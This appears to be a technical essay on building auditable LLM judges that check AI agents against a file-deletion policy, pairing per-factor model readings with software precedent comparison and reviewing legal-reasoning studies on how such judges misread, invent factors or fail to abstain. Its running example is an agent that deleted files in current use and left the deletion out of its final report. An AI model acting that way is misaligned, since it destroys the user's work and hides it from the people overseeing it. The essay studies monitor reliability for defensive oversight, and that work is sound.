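In the refund experiment, unlabeled precedents changed the verdicts of even the strongest judges. An operator can prevent this by never showing the model any precedents. The model reads only the new case and reports which factors are present. Ordinary software then compares this list with the stored cases and returns a verdict only if the a fortiori constraint forces one. (In CaseLaw, by contrast, the most similar precedents vote.)

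### One case through the design

The operator starts by turning each factor into a question. For C1, it might be "Did the user ask for a clean-up of this folder, or of a folder that contains it?" With this wording, the operator decides in advance that a request to clean up the project folder covers old_drafts. The model answers each question in a separate prompt and quotes the part of the log that supports its answer.

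For old_drafts, the answers should look like this:

| Factor | What the log contains | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| V1: files in current use | The user edited a draft that morning | Present |
| V2: user asked to be consulted | No such message | Absent |
| V3: deletion not reported | The agent's final message doesn't mention it | Present |
| C1: user asked for a clean-up | "Tidy up the project folder" | Present |
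| C2: agent created the files | The folder existed before the session | Absent |
| C3: agent made a backup | A copy command before the deletion | Present |

Suppose the case base holds Downloads (compliant), Reports (violation) and case 6 from the invented log. In case 6, the agent made a backup and then deleted a file that was in use during a clean-up. A person later confirmed that this was a violation.

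The software checks each precedent in turn. The Downloads precedent doesn't force a verdict, because those files were the agent's own and nobody was using them. The Reports precedent doesn't either, because that agent made no backup. Case 6 does, because its only violation factor, V1, is present in old_drafts, and old_drafts has no compliance factor that case 6 lacked. The software returns "violation" and lists case 6 as the reason.

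If no precedent had forced a verdict, the software would have returned "undecided" and passed the case to a person. If two precedents had forced opposite verdicts, it would have reported the conflict. In a more cautious version, an ordinary policy judge decides every case, and the software only flags verdicts that contradict a precedent.

### Can models compare cases themselves?

This design would be unnecessary if a language model could do the comparison reliably. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues tested this in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2026), using CATO's factors and hierarchy. They generated pairs of trade secret cases with four factors each and gave the models the factors as lists, so the models didn't have to find them in a text. A program that applies CATO-style rules supplied the correct answers.

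Each of the three tasks used 253 pairs. The first task was to list every distinction between the new case and the precedent. The second was to use the hierarchy to decide whether a lawyer could emphasize a given distinction, downplay it or both. The third was to list all the significant distinctions, meaning those that a lawyer can emphasize and the other side can't downplay. An answer to the first or third task counted as correct only if the whole list was right.

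| Task | Five reasoning models | Qwen3-235B without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| List the distinctions | 100% | 100% |
| Assess one distinction | 65–92% | 30% |
| List the significant distinctions | 11–34% | 0% |

GPT-5 did best on the second task, and Qwen3-235B with reasoning did best on the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash was last on both. The other two reasoning models were Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b.

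Scores fell sharply on the third task partly because one mistake makes the whole list wrong. In an example from the paper, the models had four distinctions to assess. With reasoning, Qwen assessed individual distinctions correctly 79% of the time. If four is typical, it would get the whole list right 38% of the time, and its actual score was 34%. GPT-5 was correct on 92% of individual distinctions, which would give 72% for the whole list, but no model scored above 34%, so compounding errors can't fully explain GPT-5's low score.

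The title refers to the finding that models wrote more reasoning for wrong answers than for right ones. On the second task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens when it was wrong and 3,081 when it was right. The researchers suggest that models fall into unproductive loops. A simpler explanation is that hard problems take longer and produce more errors. Reasoning clearly helped overall, since it raised Qwen's score on the second task from 30% to 79%, and the model that reasoned longest did best on the third. An operator might use unusually long reasoning as a sign that a case needs review, but these results don't show that shorter reasoning would be more accurate.

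These models all date from 2025, and current ones would probably follow a fixed set of rules much better. Even so, there is little reason to use a language model for this step. Applying the a fortiori constraint only requires comparing lists, as in the first task, and software does that perfectly with almost no compute. Software can also trace CATO's hierarchy, as the program that marked the answers did.

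### Invented factors and forced arguments

Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, looked for two other mistakes: citing factors a case doesn't have, and arguing from a precedent that has nothing in common with the new case. In May 2025, they had eight models write HYPO's three-step arguments about a new case and two precedents, again from lists of factors. GPT-4.1 then extracted the factors each argument attributed to each case, and software compared them with the lists.

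The paper reports over 90% accuracy in avoiding invented factors when an argument was possible. This sounds better than it is. The score is

$$\left(1 - \frac{N_H}{N_{GT}}\right) \times 100\%$$

where $N_H$ is the number of invented factors in an argument and $N_{GT}$ is the number of real factors in the three cases. Each case had about 12 factors, so $N_{GT}$ was about 36. GPT-4o's 99.6% on the standard task therefore means roughly one invented factor in every eight arguments, but a score of 91.4%, the lowest on that task, means about three in every argument. Many of these are probably real factors that the model assigned to the wrong case. A policy judge would make the same kind of mistake if it treated an instruction about one folder as applying to another.

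Models also left out between 15% and 58% of the factors on the standard task. Some of these omissions are harmless, because a good argument doesn't need every factor in all three cases. Most of the models also had only 500 tokens to write the argument. An operator can largely avoid both problems by asking about one factor at a time, because the model then has to address each one.

In the last test, the new case shared no factors with either precedent, and the prompt included an instruction to stop if that happened. GPT-4o stopped in 26 of 30 cases, QwQ-32B in 17 and Llama 4 Maverick in 15. Three models never stopped. In one case, a version of DeepSeek-R1 repeated the instruction in its reasoning, then wrongly identified two factors that the new case shared with a precedent.

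Newer models still often choose an authority when none fits. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of five listed holdings (the legal points that cases decided) the court had cited. For 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir had replaced the right holding with one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". On those passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked a holding 38% of the time, GPT-6 Luna 67% and Claude Haiku 5.5 81%. These are small, cheap models run at their lowest reasoning setting, so larger models with more time to reason might do better.

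The software in the factor design can't make this mistake, because it can't produce a verdict unless the factors satisfy the constraint. But an invented factor can still make a precedent appear to apply, so the verdict's reliability depends on how accurately the factors are read from the case.

### Do models represent factors internally?

Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, tested whether information about CATO's 26 factors is present inside a language model while it reads. They had a model write thousands of short passages, most illustrating one factor, for example by describing a company that keeps its formula on a shared drive with no access controls. They ran the passages through three small open models and recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers from which a model computes its output. For each factor, they trained a simple classifier to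 tell from the activations whether a passage contained that factor.

Given one new passage with the factor and one without, the classifiers ranked the one with the factor higher at least 99.8% of the time, for all 26 factors and in all three models. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activations down into thousands of separate features, was also tested. A single well-chosen feature ranked passages correctly 86% to 100% of the time, depending on the factor and the model.

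However, a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the passages was also nearly perfect. The passages about reverse engineering presumably mention it in similar words, and any model that processes text will encode some information about those words. The results therefore don't show that the models represent the legal concept separately from its usual vocabulary.

The features suggest that some distinctions between factors may be blurred. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best one for both "the information could be reverse-engineered" and "the defendant reverse-engineered it", although these facts have different legal effects. A model reading an agent's log might similarly confuse "the agent could have made a backup" with "the agent made a backup".

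A better test would keep the words and change the facts, as Zhang and Ashley propose. For the file policy, one log could contain "check with me before you delete anything" as the user's instruction, and another could contain the same sentence in a document that the agent opened. If a classifier could tell these logs apart by the model's activations, an operator of an open model could use it to check the model's answers. For example, if the classifier detects that the user asked to be consulted but the model answers "absent", a person should look at the log. But the classifier would show only that the activations contain this information. Researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the answers change to find out whether the model uses it.

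### Reading factors in real cases

Short passages written to illustrate one factor are among the easiest texts to label for factors. Zhang and Ashley had a person check 220 of the model-made labels, and 217 (98.6%) were right. But they had already discarded passages where the labeling models didn't confirm the intended factor, so an operator shouldn't expect the same accuracy on real logs.

Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), at the University of Liverpool, tried to identify factors in real judgments. *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning* uses 673 cases about the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Its symbolic model has five issues, such as whether the trial took a reasonable time, with 18 intermediate factors below them and 34 detailed factors at the bottom. Fixed rules determine each level from the one below. The researchers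 trained a separate network for each issue and factor to predict, from the court's description of the facts, whether that issue or factor was relevant to the case.

| Level | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the more common answer | F1 for relevant items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | 81.0% | 78.9% | 55% |
| Intermediate factors | 88.2% | 89.0% | 37% |
| Detailed factors | 88.2% | 90.0% | 38% |

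Most factors are irrelevant to most cases, so a program that always answers "irrelevant" gets high accuracy without identifying a single relevant factor. The networks found some of the relevant factors, but far too few for software to decide cases from them. They also did only the easier part of the task, since they didn't have to predict whether the court thought the state had met each requirement.

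Current language models are much stronger than these networks and would probably do better. Disagreement between people may be a more lasting limit. The labels came from 27 law students, whose agreement, measured with a version of kappa for groups, was 0.55 for cases where the court found a violation and 0.57 for the others. Mumford and colleagues consider this substantial agreement for a list of 23 items. But if trained people often disagree about whether a factor applies, a model that matches one of them will often contradict another.

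The rules that derive an outcome from the factors are much more reliable. Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, built a tool for the same part of the Convention that matched the court's decisions 97% of the time on its first pass. In models of this kind, the user decides which of the lowest-level factors the facts satisfy, and the software works out the outcome. They compare it with JURI Says, a program that learned from past cases and predicts new ones without such a model. JURI Says was originally right in about 70–85% of cases, but its overall accuracy had fallen to 59% by July 2022. The comparison is unfair to JURI Says because it had to predict new decisions without a person interpreting the facts.

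Both Liverpool results fit those from IBP, which became much less accurate when a program rather than a person identified the factors. In each case, the software did well once somebody had read the facts correctly. Language models have made that reading easier to automate. Ashley (2026), in *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation*, calls the older knowledge-based systems "passé" but argues that their factors and argument patterns can still guide language models, which with suitable prompts can identify factors and even their strength.

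### How reading errors add up

Suppose a model reads each of the file policy's six factors correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it reads all six correctly is

$$0.95^6 \approx 0.74$$

More than a quarter of cases would therefore have at least one mistake in the list. With CATO's 26 factors, 26% of cases would have no mistakes. To get all six factors right in 95% of cases, the model would need to read each one correctly about 99.1% of the time.

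But a mistake in the list doesn't always change the verdict. With Downloads, Reports and case 6 as precedents, these are the effects of each possible single error on old_drafts:

| Misreading | Result |
|---|---|
| Misses that the files were in use (V1) | Undecided |
| Invents a request to be consulted (V2) | Violation |
| Misses that the agent didn't report the deletion (V3) | Violation |
| Misses the clean-up request (C1) | Violation |
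| Wrongly decides that the agent created the files (C2) | Undecided |
| Misses the backup (C3) | Violation |

The software returns "violation" whenever the model reads V1 and C2 correctly, which happens 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). The 74% figure is therefore too pessimistic for this case. The software returns "undecided" 9.5% of the time and "compliant", the wrong verdict, only 0.2% of the time, because that takes at least two specific errors. The main harm is extra work for the people who review undecided cases.

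The result depends on the precedents. Without case 6, the precedents don't decide old_drafts, but a model that misses the backup makes it look like Reports. In about 5% of readings, the software would then return a verdict that the precedents don't justify.

Errors in stored cases are more dangerous, since they affect every later comparison. Suppose the model misses V1 when it reads case 6. The case base then contains a violation with no violation factors, despite a clean-up request and a backup. Under the a fortiori constraint, this precedent would require a verdict of "violation" in every case where the agent hadn't created the files, or half of the 64 combinations. The precedent wouldn't even conflict with Downloads, where the agent had created the files. A person should therefore check the factors of each precedent before storing it, and the software should reject any precedent with no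 factor on the winning side.

If the model answers each question three times and the software takes the majority answer, accuracy per factor rises from 95% to 99.3%, and all six factors are right 96% of the time. As with verdicts, though, voting reduces only random errors. To find errors the model makes consistently, an operator can have people label the factors in a sample of logs and check the model's errors on each factor separately.

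### Checking the rationale instead

An operator who doesn't want to write a list of factors could let the judge reason freely and check that its reasoning is consistent. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a safety judge with two such checks. The first is whether the rationale applies the policy correctly to the case, and the second is whether the verdict follows from the rationale. A judge can fail the second check by describing a risk and then returning "safe", or by describing nothing harmful and then returning "unsafe".

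The training has two stages. First, a larger model writes rationales for cases with known labels, and the researchers keep only those that score well on

$$S = \lambda S_{\text{grounding}} + (1-\lambda) S_{\text{entailment}}$$

where the two scores on the right correspond to the two checks and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The judge learns from the rationales that remain. In the second stage, the researchers identify the parts of the network that are most involved in writing the rationale and in choosing the verdict. They then train the judge to keep the two linked in the way they are in good examples.

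The 7B version's average F1 was 81.6% on harmful prompts and 81.7% on harmful responses, less than a percentage point above GuardReasoner-8B, the best earlier judge in the comparison. Most of the improvement over ordinary models came from the first stage. Removing the second stage lowered F1 by only 0.5 points on prompts and 0.9 on responses.

The average consistency score on prompts rose from about 8.0 for the untrained model to 9.4. Some of this rise was expected because the researchers had used the same score to select the training examples. A more general training method, DPO, reached an even higher consistency score on prompts but a slightly lower F1, so a judge can become more consistent with its own reasoning without becoming more accurate. Averaging the two checks also lets a good score on one hide a failure on the other, so for an audit it is better to require each case to pass both.

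These checks cover one case at a time, so they can't detect unequal treatment. Suppose a judge reasons in one case that "tidy up" authorizes deletion and in an identical case that it doesn't. Both rationales are defensible readings of the policy, and each verdict follows from its rationale, so both cases pass. With the factor design, the difference would show up as two different answers to the same question.

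An explicit structure of factors would also make the second check unnecessary, because the software computes the verdict from the factors. The first check becomes six narrower ones, such as whether the quoted message is a request to be consulted. This partly addresses Sadhu and colleagues' warning that a model's legal citations are not sufficient evidence of faithful reasoning. A language model may cite a precedent that had no effect on its verdict, but any precedent the software cites did determine the verdict. A model could still reach a verdict from an overall impression and adjust its answers to fit. Asking about each factor separately, without showing the model any verdicts, makes that harder but doesn't rule it out.

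### Finding the mistake, and paying for the list

The strongest argument for the factor design is that an operator can find out what went wrong and fix it:

| Problem | How it shows up | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread a factor | The quoted passage doesn't support the answer | Correct the answer and test that question on other logs |
| A precedent has the wrong verdict | The factors are right, but reviewers reject the result | Overrule the precedent |
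| The list omits a relevant fact | Reviewers want different verdicts for cases with identical factors | Add a factor and reread the stored cases |

The people affected can use the same information. Collenette and colleagues point out that the losing side in court has a right to know why it lost, partly so it can appeal. If the software finds a violation because the files were in current use, the agent's operator can reply that the "edit" that morning was an automatic save. That is a claim about one fact, which a reviewer can check in the log. Better writing can help this kind of appeal only if it changes how someone reads that fact.

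The list of factors takes work to write and maintain. In the Liverpool project, students labeled only about six to ten cases an hour, even though they read just the court's reasoning. A pilot had shown that labeling the 34 detailed factors directly would be too demanding, so the researchers inferred those labels from the level above. Six factors are manageable for one rule about deleting files, but a policy with 30 rules and six factors each would need 180 questions per case, and every question would need tested definitions. Adding a factor later would also mean rereading every precedent.

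The bigger risk is that the list leaves out something important, such as whether the agent only moved old_drafts to the trash. If the operator counts this as a deletion, case 6 still forces "violation", although a judge that read the whole log might have noticed the difference. An operator could add a final question about whether the log contains any other fact that bears on permission or loss, and send the case to a person if the answer is yes. But this brings back the open-ended judgment the list was meant to avoid, and a model that answers yes too often would send nearly everything to people.

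None of these studies tests the full design on a policy judge. The legal experiments either start from finished lists of factors or test only the reading of factors from the case text, and ConsisGuard has no factors or precedents. A direct test would have the same model decide the same agent logs twice, once with a plain verdict and once through factors and software. It would compare accuracy, how often verdicts change on reruns, results on pairs that differ in one relevant or irrelevant fact, and the share of cases sent to a person. It should include some logs with important facts that the list of factors omits, because the factor design is most likely to do worse on those.

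Until somebody runs such a test, it is safer to use the software to flag verdicts than to decide cases. Demir's results give a rough idea of how many unnecessary reviews flagging could add. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong holding on 18.4% of items. When Demir accepted its answer only if a second model, pplx-decider, gave the same one, that share fell to 9.4%. But the share of items sent to a person even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. On these figures, the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer is at least 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review.

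The second model also came from a different company. If an operator used one model both to judge the old_drafts case and to read its factors, a misreading of "tidy up" could affect both results, and the software would have nothing to flag.
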